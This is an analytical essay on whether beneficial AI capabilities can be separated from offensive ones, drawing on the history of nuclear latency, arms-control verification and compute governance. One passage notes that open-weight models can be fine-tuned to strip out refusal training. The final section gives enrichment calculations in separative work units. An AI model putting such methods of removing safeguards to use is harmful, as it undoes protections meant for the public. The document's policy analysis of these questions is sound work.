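# Can Beneficial AI Capabilities Be Developed Without Latent Offensive Capability? The Evidence from Nuclear Latency and from AI

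## Nuclear latency and the question it raises for AI

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. It exists because some of the plants that supply fuel for power stations can also supply the explosive core of a bomb. A state that owns such a plant is much closer to having weapons than a state without one, even if it has no interest in them. Artificial intelligence (AI) similarly raises the question of whether beneficial capabilities can be developed without offensive ones. A model that can find and repair flaws in software may also be able to exploit them, and a model that helps biologists understand viruses may also help someone make a dangerous one.

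The nuclear case offers about eighty years of evidence. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that acquired the means to make bomb material between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to build bombs. An optimist would conclude that a state can hold a dangerous capability for decades without acting on it, while a pessimist would answer that the capability still spread to 31 countries, 21 of which mainly lacked a decision to build a bomb. They disagree about whether success means preventing the capability from existing or preventing people from using it.

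### What reactors, enrichment and reprocessing do

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. With enough material packed together, this chain reaction becomes an explosion in a fraction of a second. Bomb-makers have relied on two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, and both are hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of the uranium in the ground. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same but cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction by itself. Plutonium barely occurs in nature.

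Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is usually done with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% uranium-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges can produce all three, and an operator who wants bomb material continues enriching past the levels used for fuel.

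In a reactor, fission heats water to make steam that drives a turbine, while some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. The plutonium stays mixed into the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and chemically extracts the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon. So a reactor alone does not give a state a bomb. Sagan (2010) explains in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that a state that wants to build its own weapon needs either the ability to enrich uranium or a large reactor together with a reprocessing plant. People in the field abbreviate enrichment and reprocessing as ENR.

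In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) divides building a usable weapon into three steps: obtaining the fissile material, turning it into a working device, and fitting the device to a delivery system such as a missile. Specialists widely regard the first step as by far the hardest, because it takes an industrial plant and equipment that exporters watch closely, whereas the basic physics of bomb design has been public for decades. The later steps are not trivial, though. Reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, indicated that Iran still lacked a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system after years of enriching uranium.

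The good uses of nuclear technology are therefore fairly easy to separate from the bad ones. Most of the danger comes from two kinds of plant, and a country can run power stations without either if it buys fuel from elsewhere. It is far from clear that AI has such a narrow bottleneck.

### Latency, hedging and breakout time

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability and has not yet used it to acquire weapons. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a report on a workshop in Washington, defines latency more broadly, as possession of "many or all" of the technologies, materials, expertise and other resources that a weapon requires. Latency is legal. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and may pursue peaceful nuclear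 technology. It is disputed whether that amounts to a right to enrich.

Latency is a fact about equipment and skill, and the participants at Pilat's workshop recognised that it reveals nothing about intentions. A state hedges when it deliberately keeps nuclear weapons within reach without deciding to build them. Ariel Levite identified hedging as a national strategy in its own right, between pursuing nuclear weapons and abandoning them. The political scientist Vipin Narang describes the most committed hedgers, in a phrase from the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb*, as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

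To outside observers, a state that runs a fuel plant to keep open the option of building a bomb can look exactly like one that runs it only for civilian purposes. Japan is the standard example, and scholars disagree about its motives. Fuhrmann and Tkach think Japan may have built its plants partly to keep that option open, while one participant at Pilat's workshop argued that it wanted them for industry and prestige.

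Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The best-known estimates are for Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% and limited its centrifuges, which kept breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began expanding its enrichment programme in 2019, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week". That month, the IAEA counted 408.6 kg of Iranian uranium enriched up to 60% (Fortune, 2025). About 42 kg of this uranium would in theory be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for nine.

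Breakout time, here a week, covers only producing the material for a bomb, not building the bomb itself. In 2022, US officials separately estimated that the remaining work would take about a year, and in March 2023 the top US general spoke of "several months". The one-year breakout figure also rested on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government thought secret ones more likely. Negotiators used breakout time anyway, the Congressional Research Service explains, because it gave them an unclassified number to bargain over.

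### Why nobody agrees on the number of latent states

Most counts of latent states fall between the low 30s and 69, and much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Fuhrmann and Tkach attribute the figure of 69 to Frank Barnaby, whose definition might include any state with a civilian nuclear programme. They also mention a much stricter definition, met by only five countries, that covers states without nuclear weapons that can make nuclear fuel in large-scale plants.

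Sagan reviewed the older counts and found that they had mostly measured the wrong thing. Stephen Meyer scored countries on ten technical and economic indicators and counted 34 latent states for 1982. He could not observe bomb-making expertise directly, so he inferred that a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had specialists in explosives and electronics if it had factories for cars, radios and televisions. Richard Stoll updated the data and counted 48 states for 1992, assuming that any country could buy uranium on the world market. Neither considered whether a country could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the indicators in 2007, and their scores for 2001 put Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb in 2006.

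Another often-repeated figure, 40 countries, comes from a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. He cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons if they had the fissile material. Greenpeace repeated the figure without that condition and said making the weapons would take "several months".

Sagan argues that this literature confused self-sufficiency, meaning how far a state could run a weapons programme without outside help, with latency, meaning how quickly it could have a weapon from its current position. He also doubts that any general measure of latency can work, and calls it likely "a chimera". States at the same technical level will take different lengths of time, depending on their politics, their urgency and what they want to build. Outsiders often estimated that Japan would need six months to a year. The estimate in an internal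 Japanese study was reportedly three to five years, because it was for a miniaturised warhead on a missile. Estimates also differ for states that already have some enrichment capacity. Fuhrmann, writing in War on the Rocks, suggests perhaps a few months, while one engineering model that Sagan reviews gives about four years from a prototype plant.

Counting ENR plants avoids the main difficulty, and recent counts made this way are similar: 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach, 32 in Whitlark and Mehta, and 33 in Fuhrmann's later data. But these counts still include countries with very small plants. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had some reactors and a small reprocessing facility outside Belgrade, as Fuhrmann recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of his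 book. Fuhrmann deals with such cases by separating partial latency, the ability to make laboratory quantities measured in grams, from the ability to make enough material for at least one bomb. According to Sverre Lodgaard's summary, 13 countries reached only partial latency, 10 could make enough for a bomb but went no further, and 10 armed themselves. By the stricter standard, only 20 of the 33 countries have ever been able to make enough material for a bomb.

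By contrast, Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, argues that latency is a continuum and that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to, since nobody can erase the know-how from human minds. He is probably right over a long enough period. But a definition that covers nearly every country is no help in deciding where to send inspectors, and Ford himself grants that how close a country is to a bomb matters a great deal.

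The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Meyer could learn something about a country's industry from its car factories, but very little about its bombs. A model's average score on general tests may be just as poor a guide to whether it can break into a network. The relevant measure is its capability profile, meaning how well it does on particular tasks.

### Where an AI model's abilities come from

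Some participants at Pilat's workshop saw nuclear latency as a special case of "strategic latency", the potential for surprise in any powerful technology with both civilian and military uses. Pilat's examples in 2014 included nanotechnology and biotechnology but not AI, which also fits the description.

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code, adjusting the numbers repeatedly to improve the predictions. They do not choose the resulting skills one by one. A model trained on a lot of code learns to program, and also learns a good deal about how programs fail. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on feedback,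 so that it follows instructions or does a particular job better. Part of fine-tuning is refusal training, in which the model learns to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but often does not remove it.

Other protections sit outside the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block some of them. This works while the company keeps the weights closed, so that customers can only send text and receive text. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download it, run it without filters, and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The developer cannot take the download back. But publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study the model and lets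 users keep their data on their own machines, and a rule against publication would sacrifice these benefits.

### Removal cost, recovery cost and three conditions

How separable a beneficial capability is from the dangerous capability next to it depends on two quantities. The removal loss is how much of the benefit, at a useful level of the beneficial capability, disappears when someone takes the dangerous part out or keeps it out from the start. The recovery effort is how much time, money, data and skill it would take to put the dangerous part back. The two capabilities are more separable when the removal loss is small and the recovery effort is large.

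Separating a beneficial capability from an offensive one requires keeping the benefits while making the offensive capability hard to recover. Refusal training usually leaves a model about as useful for everything else, but the offensive capability is usually easy to recover once the weights are public. Closing every reactor in a country would make a weapons capability harder to recover, but the country would lose the electricity.

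The nuclear literature already contains rough estimates of recovery time, though it doesn't use that term. In 1977 a team led by Albert Wohlstetter estimated the time to a first bomb at one year for states with fissile material at hand, four years for states with a reactor but no means of extracting the plutonium, and at least six years for states starting from nothing. Sagan thinks the last figure is too low and objects that the team reasoned from American experience. The ordering is still plausible. By these estimates, a state with a reactor but no fissile material at hand and no plant to extract it would need about three years longer to build a bomb than a state that has the material.

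A dangerous capability can be in one of three conditions:

- **Absent.** Of the 69 countries that Fuhrmann and Tkach examined because they had run a research reactor, 38 never pursued enrichment or reprocessing. A language model is in a similar position if its developer kept virology out of the training data and the model did not pick the subject up some other way.
- **Present but costly to reach.** Iran under the 2015 deal had centrifuges and was at least a year from a bomb's worth of uranium. The AI counterpart is an open-weight model that has gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to make a trained model lose selected knowledge, if an attacker would need good data and real skill to restore what it lost.
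- **Present but governed.** Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards, as Alvin Chew points out in RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026). An AI company can likewise reserve a model's full hacking ability for vetted security teams, as Anthropic has done with some Claude models.

The conditions overlap (Iran under the deal had inspectors as well as limits), but they fail in different ways. An absent capability stays absent when a government falls or a company changes its policy, at least until someone starts building it. A capability that is hard to reach becomes easier to reach as people learn. US officials told the Congressional Research Service that even a full return to the 2015 limits would no longer have restored the one-year breakout time, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges. Governance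 can stop almost overnight. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the US and Israeli air strikes of June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran had still not let them back into the bombed sites, or into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before. The agency believes that Iran's enriched uranium, including about 440 kg at up to 60%, is still in the country.

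## When civilian and military uses of a technology can be told apart

An inspector in an enrichment plant cannot tell from the centrifuges alone whether their owner wants reactor fuel or a bomb. Similarly, nobody can tell from the chips in a data centre whether its operator is training a model to design medicines or to break into networks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain systematically when outsiders can tell the difference and what happens to arms control when they can't.

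The two political scientists start from the fact that almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian value. This makes it hard to blame failed arms control on dual use. So they replace the yes-or-no question of whether a technology is dual-use with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use. Integration is how widely the civilian economy and the armed forces use it.

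Neither measure is the same as separability. Nuclear power can do without fuel plants, for example, but outsiders still find it hard to judge a fuel plant's purpose. The theory therefore applies mostly to dangerous capabilities that already exist and that someone hopes to govern.

### Detection and disclosure

Four attributes determine distinguishability:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour and a cargo ship does not, whereas some lethal biological agents with peaceful uses are too small to see.
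- **Development pathway.** Some weapons need their own equipment and production methods, and others come off the same line as civilian goods.
- **Deployment.** In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at well-known launch centres, while nuclear missiles sat in underground silos.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

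Integration depends on the range of jobs a technology does (its pervasiveness) and on what each further unit costs (its marginal cost), because cheap technology spreads. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, since the two can differ a lot. Armies use artillery everywhere, but its main civilian job is setting off avalanches. Chemistry is the reverse, with chemical weapons confined to a few specialised units while the chemical industry reaches into most of the economy.

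Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so inspectors need closer or more frequent access. When integration is also high, that access reveals too much about the host. Suppose two rivals banned armed drones and let each other's inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors would learn whether the factories were secretly making weapons, but also how many drones the other side could build in a war, which buildings to bomb first, and perhaps how its companies make their best power systems. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks or its car industry.

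States can usually cope with a technology that is widely used, or with one whose military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. If they can recognise the weapon from a distance, they can rely on satellites and spies and keep inspectors out. If the technology is not widely used, they can let inspectors in without exposing many secrets. When a technology is both widely used and hard to distinguish, states need inspectors, but letting them in would expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

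| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrowly used** | Few obstacles. Long-range rockets after 1970: the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the superpowers agreed limits on missiles. | Detection problem. Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections. |
| **Widely used** | Disclosure problem. Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and relied on national intelligence. | Dead zone. Spacecraft after 1970: three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. |

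The civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both programmes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks collapsed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger to carry heavier loads, while missiles were housed in hardened silos, and American analysts could tell the two apart without on-site inspections. Satellites and other spacecraft became harder to tell apart by use. Early satellites had a few recognisable purposes, but a later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

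### How well the theory fits 24 weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology they could identify that states have used since about 1760 to arm themselves with a distinct weapon or weapon platform. They found 24 and checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They split technologies whose character changed over time into separate periods, which gave 29 episodes in total. They scored each episode high or low on both measures, then examined what states had tried to negotiate.

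*Dual Use Deception* tests the theory against whether states signed a treaty, what kind of monitoring the treaty contained, and whether negotiators had worried about detection or disclosure. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, falls in the dead zone, where the theory expects no agreement, but the paper still counts it as moderate support because the convention has no means of verification. On this standard, the paper's results table rates support as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, and no episode counts against the theory.

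The best evidence comes from the negotiations over anti-satellite weapons, because the archives show what negotiators were thinking. When the Carter administration sought a ban in 1978, its officials expected verification to be extremely difficult. The Soviets kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that some systems built for other missions were inherently able to attack satellites, and that inspections could expose too much. Bad relations alone do not explain the failure, because the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, in June 1979 while making little progress on satellites.

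A theory with no failures in 29 attempts deserves some suspicion, though, and the scoring leaves a lot to judgement. The codebook tells the coder to weigh the attributes and choose "high" or "low", but gives no formula. Air defence systems were scored as highly integrated despite being expensive, because their many uses were judged to matter more.

The scoring of chemistry and biology is a bigger problem. The results table rates both chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology as hard to distinguish, with narrow military use and wide civilian use. Yet it puts biotechnology in the dead zone and chemistry with nuclear technology, among the cases that have only a detection problem. Chemistry got a treaty with intrusive inspections and biology got one without, so each placement happens to match the outcome. The paper justifies chemistry's place by the narrow military role of chemical weapons,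 but it describes biological weapons in the same terms. It seems the two scores alone cannot separate a difficult case from a hopeless one.

The dead zone also holds only five episodes. One is motor vehicles, for which the table records no attempt at an agreement. That is weak evidence that technology was the obstacle, since states may never have wanted a limit. In three others (space, drones and cyber weapons), states considered negotiations and then abandoned them. The theory is plausible and the case studies are careful, but this is thin evidence for concluding that control of a new technology cannot work.

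### Nuclear technology and AI in the table

Nuclear technology scores badly on all four attributes of distinguishability. The same plants serve civilian and military purposes, and the two pathways overlap until the last stage, when engineers build the weapon. In 1957 the CIA judged that a country with fairly large reactors and processing facilities would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. Conversion also gets faster as a country accumulates material, which is why the US State Department concluded in 1968 that the states with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be closest to a bomb.

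Inspection was acceptable because nuclear technology has so few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they feared losing were nuclear. They also thought inspection would help them by showing the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was correspondingly narrow, leaving the production of fissile material legal but subject to inspection.

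Vaynman and Volpe do not score AI, but their conclusion clearly places it in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like peaceful ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart, and states would refuse because they would use the same methods in their other forces and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities. An outsider can see the effects of an attack without examining the tools behind it, but the two acknowledge that the response then comes after the damage.

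That verdict goes further than their test supports. They describe AI as an enabling technology, and they deliberately left enabling technologies out of the 24, along with components such as semiconductors. This was reasonable, because states have had little to gain from jointly limiting electricity or engines, so the lack of treaties on them is almost no evidence about verification. But the exclusion means that nobody has tested the theory on the class of technology that includes AI.

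Two years later, in a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they still placed AI in the dead zone but were more hopeful and proposed a way out. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets.

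The history of rockets suggests that a technology's civilian and military uses can become easier to tell apart, but it is not an encouraging precedent for a cartel. Missiles and space rockets diverged because their jobs called for different machines, and no one had to enforce the difference. In AI, commercial pressure instead pushes developers towards general models that can do almost any job.

### Four stages in the life of a model

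A single score for AI may be too crude. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, looks at the inputs to a model, the model itself, the system built around it, and its deployment, and argues that civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart at some of these stages than at others.

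The inputs to an AI system reveal little about whether its use is civilian or military. He rates data as low in distinguishability, algorithms as very low, and computing power as low to medium. One exception is the data for fine-tuning, because a model's owner chooses it for a particular purpose. A collection of labelled satellite images of missile launchers reveals more about that purpose than a copy of the web does. But fine-tuning takes few resources, so a civilian model can become a military one quickly, which leaves outsiders little time to act on the best clue they have.

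Civilian and military uses of the model itself become harder to tell apart as the model becomes more capable. Long-term planning, for example, is useful to both a logistics company and an army's general staff, so the skill cannot be labeled civilian or military. In addition, developers can find out what a model can do only by testing it, and they may miss some capabilities, whereas a missile's range is known.

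Uses are easier to tell apart at the level of the whole system, where Hickey rates distinguishability as high for hardware and medium for software. His example is Aegis, an American missile defence system. A foundation model that had learned to predict the path of medium-range missiles might also predict the path of long-range ones, but the interceptors in Aegis's launch tubes could not reach them. Because Aegis could do so little against Russian missiles, Vladimir Putin was able to support its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009.

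Whether civilian and military uses can be told apart at deployment depends on how much the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the same models. Hickey suggests thinking of this as a conversion rate, *y*/*x*, where an *x* percent improvement in civilian capability leads to a *y* percent improvement in military capability. A ratio close to 1 means the two are nearly impossible to distinguish. In mid-2024 he thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work, and he expected it to rise as they improved. He expected drones to keep using small specialised models that run on board, but he thought the armed forces would want much the same capabilities as civilian users for scientific research and military planning.

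These ratings are one analyst's judgement and are not backed by case studies, but they lead to a practical recommendation that states should limit weapon platforms rather than models. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took this approach by banning ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Hickey also proposes a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states would test each other's models directly. Test results reveal less than inspecting a model's internals would, so this might ease the disclosure problem, at least for models that are already public. For military models, the choice of tests would itself be sensitive.

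Limits on platforms have a serious gap, however. Hardware is the easiest thing to recognise, but some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as breaking into networks, need no special hardware.

### Copyable weights and countable chips

A more basic objection to the nuclear comparison is that fissile material is scarce and heavy, while a model is a file. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that outsiders can fairly easily notice a country moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border. By contrast, little can stop an open-weight model from spreading. Governments also lack the monopoly on expertise that they had over the early bomb, since companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

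Contrary to what Vaynman and Volpe found, Klyman and Piliero also claim that a sharp line separates civilian from military nuclear programmes. They go too far in saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since the plutonium can go into reactor fuel. The disagreement is partly about which facilities to look at, because a power reactor running on imported fuel is easy to recognise as civilian and a fuel plant is not. Klyman and Piliero's point that fuel plants are a bottleneck still holds, and they see no counterpart to it in AI.

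The usual candidate for a substitute is computing hardware, or "compute". Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the only machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable because large training runs use a lot of power in buildings that are hard to hide, excludable because governments can block chip sales, and quantifiable because operators can count the arithmetic operations in a training run.

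Some laws already use that count. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators rely on the figures developers report, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms that could fill the gap and rated how close each is to working. Several are available now. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can identify AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their work. Meters on power lines can detect a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

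An arms control treaty would need more than this, and the mechanisms it would need most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, other countries are learning to make advanced chips, which reduces the concentration of production that the scheme depends on. Ansari does at least set a realistic standard. The aim, as with IAEA inspections, would be to detect cheating, because preventing it entirely is out of reach.

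Even with better meters, other problems would remain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so a control on the material applies to every bomb. A control on training applies only until the model is trained, because anyone with the weights can then copy them for almost nothing and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

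In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers what would happen if the United States and China agreed to declare all training runs above a certain size. The clusters would be visible, but one cluster may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload, and would also learn how quickly the other side could mobilise its computing power. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states restrict access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic critics use those doubts to demand more access. He also warns that the size of a training run will become a less reliable measure of capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of training, and some models gain new abilities without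 a new training run by computing for longer when they answer. He still thinks training compute is worth monitoring for now, as an early warning.

Compute is far from being AI's equivalent of uranium. In the appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts them in the dead zone. Hardware controls get around this by counting chips and operations regardless of their purpose. Measuring uranium enrichment gives a clue to purpose, because a stock enriched far beyond what power reactors use needs explaining, but no number of operations indicates what a model is for. A cap on training would hold back a model for designing vaccines as much as one for designing toxins, so much beneficial capability would be lost along with the offensive capability. Compute controls can limit how powerful models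 become and who gets to build them, but they can't select for a safer mix of capabilities.

### Is the comparison worth making?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, rejects the nuclear analogy for three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips, but Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China on a large scale. Third, a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and the difference is enormous, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. The commentary concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would waste effort, and recommends standards bodies like those for civil aviation and telecommunications. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy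 in the United States (NIPP, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing both make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped by treaty.

The point about breadth is the strongest, and Vaynman and Volpe also make it. The point about inputs is overstated, because smuggling shows that chip controls can be evaded, not that they achieve nothing. Even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time.

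The third objection applies to comparing AI with nuclear *weapons*. It is much weaker against a comparison with nuclear latency, which also comes in degrees, as the range of breakout times shows. A model's ability to do harm varies in much the same way, as does the effort needed to bring it out.

Defenders of the analogy mostly avoid claiming that the two technologies are alike. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many don't rely on a close similarity. Some use nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, to specify how AI differs. Others identify mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. A plan for AI that froze the current ranking of countries would probably meet the same response.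 A third group points to how radical the proposals of the 1940s were to get ambitious ideas considered now.

This defence is fair but modest. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and recommend something for AI, so her review is better evidence of how supporters use the analogy than of whether they are right to use it. A precedent that is valuable because it shows what won't work also gives no reason to expect that inspections or export controls will work.

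A few writers make the stronger claim. Mauricio Baker, one of those in Hatz's review, argues that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states concentrate on chips and start preparing early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical weapons treaty systems as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The chemical precedent may be more useful, because chemistry, like AI, is used in much of the civilian economy, and its treaty still provides for intrusive inspections, with limits that companies pressed for to protect their trade secrets. However, chemical weapons had only a small role in most armed forces, so states gave up little by letting inspectors look for them. States are unlikely to think they would give up as little by accepting inspections of AI.

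## Attempts to make nuclear power unusable for weapons

Inspections and treaties are meant to prevent the misuse of plants that could help make weapons. Since 1946, engineers have also looked for a form of nuclear power that nobody could use for weapons. They never found one, but they did make some peaceful nuclear technology much harder to misuse.

### Safe and dangerous activities

Attempts to make nuclear power unusable for weapons began with the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became the basis of the Baruch Plan. Most people call the document the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants who wrote it.

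The consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work. But they thought countries would find a monopoly over all nuclear work too burdensome and stop supporting it, so they separated dangerous activities from safe ones. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: obtaining uranium, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and making these into weapons. They called an activity safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended and even with very little supervision.

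The consultants considered radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors clearly safe. They considered power reactors marginal, but would accept them if the reactors burned "denatured" material and contained no extra uranium or thorium that could turn into new bomb material. Modern power stations would fail that test, because most of their fuel is uranium-238, some of which becomes plutonium. The activities the consultants listed as dangerous included mining and enriching uranium, and making and extracting plutonium.

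The safe reactors would need fuel from dangerous plants, which would generate power as a by-product. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant, so about half of all nuclear power would have to stay with the international authority. A country could limit itself to safe reactors only if someone else ran the dangerous plants. The consultants concluded that no nuclear programme could rely on technical means alone to rule out the production of bomb material.

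### Denaturing and its limits

Denaturing means mixing an explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element that makes the mixture unusable in bombs. The two isotopes are chemically the same, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. Separating them takes a plant like the one the wartime bomb project built at Oak Ridge, though it could be smaller. The consultants thought denatured material would still work in reactors with no essential loss. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel of one power reactor running on denatured material might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

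The press made too much of denaturing, which Time called the "heart & soul" of the report. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together a group of its scientists, and the State Department (1946) released their clarification on 9 April, twelve days after the report came out. The twelve signatories, including Oppenheimer, wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country that first had to build a separation plant would probably need one to three years to reverse the denaturing, but a country with a plant ready would need only months. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less effective but not impossible.

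How hard it is to recover weapons-usable material from denatured fuel depends mostly on whether an enrichment plant already exists. This still matters because today's power-station fuel is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238.

### How far reactor fuel is from bomb material

Enriching natural uranium to 4% uranium-235 takes most of the work needed to enrich it to 90%.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The number of units depends only on the masses and uranium-235 shares of what goes into the plant and what comes out, and the type of machine makes no difference. The standard formula is:

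work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 shares. V measures how thoroughly the two isotopes are separated. If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the waste contains 0.3%, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 218 kg of feed and leaves about 217 kg of waste. The three terms come to 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 units.

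An operator who starts from material that is already enriched has much less left to do:

| Starting material | Units still needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of work already done | Share already done if leftovers are reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 193 | 0% | 0% |
| 4% (power-station fuel) | 65 | 66% | 74% |
| 20% (some research reactor fuel) | 18 | 90% | 92% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 98% | 98% |

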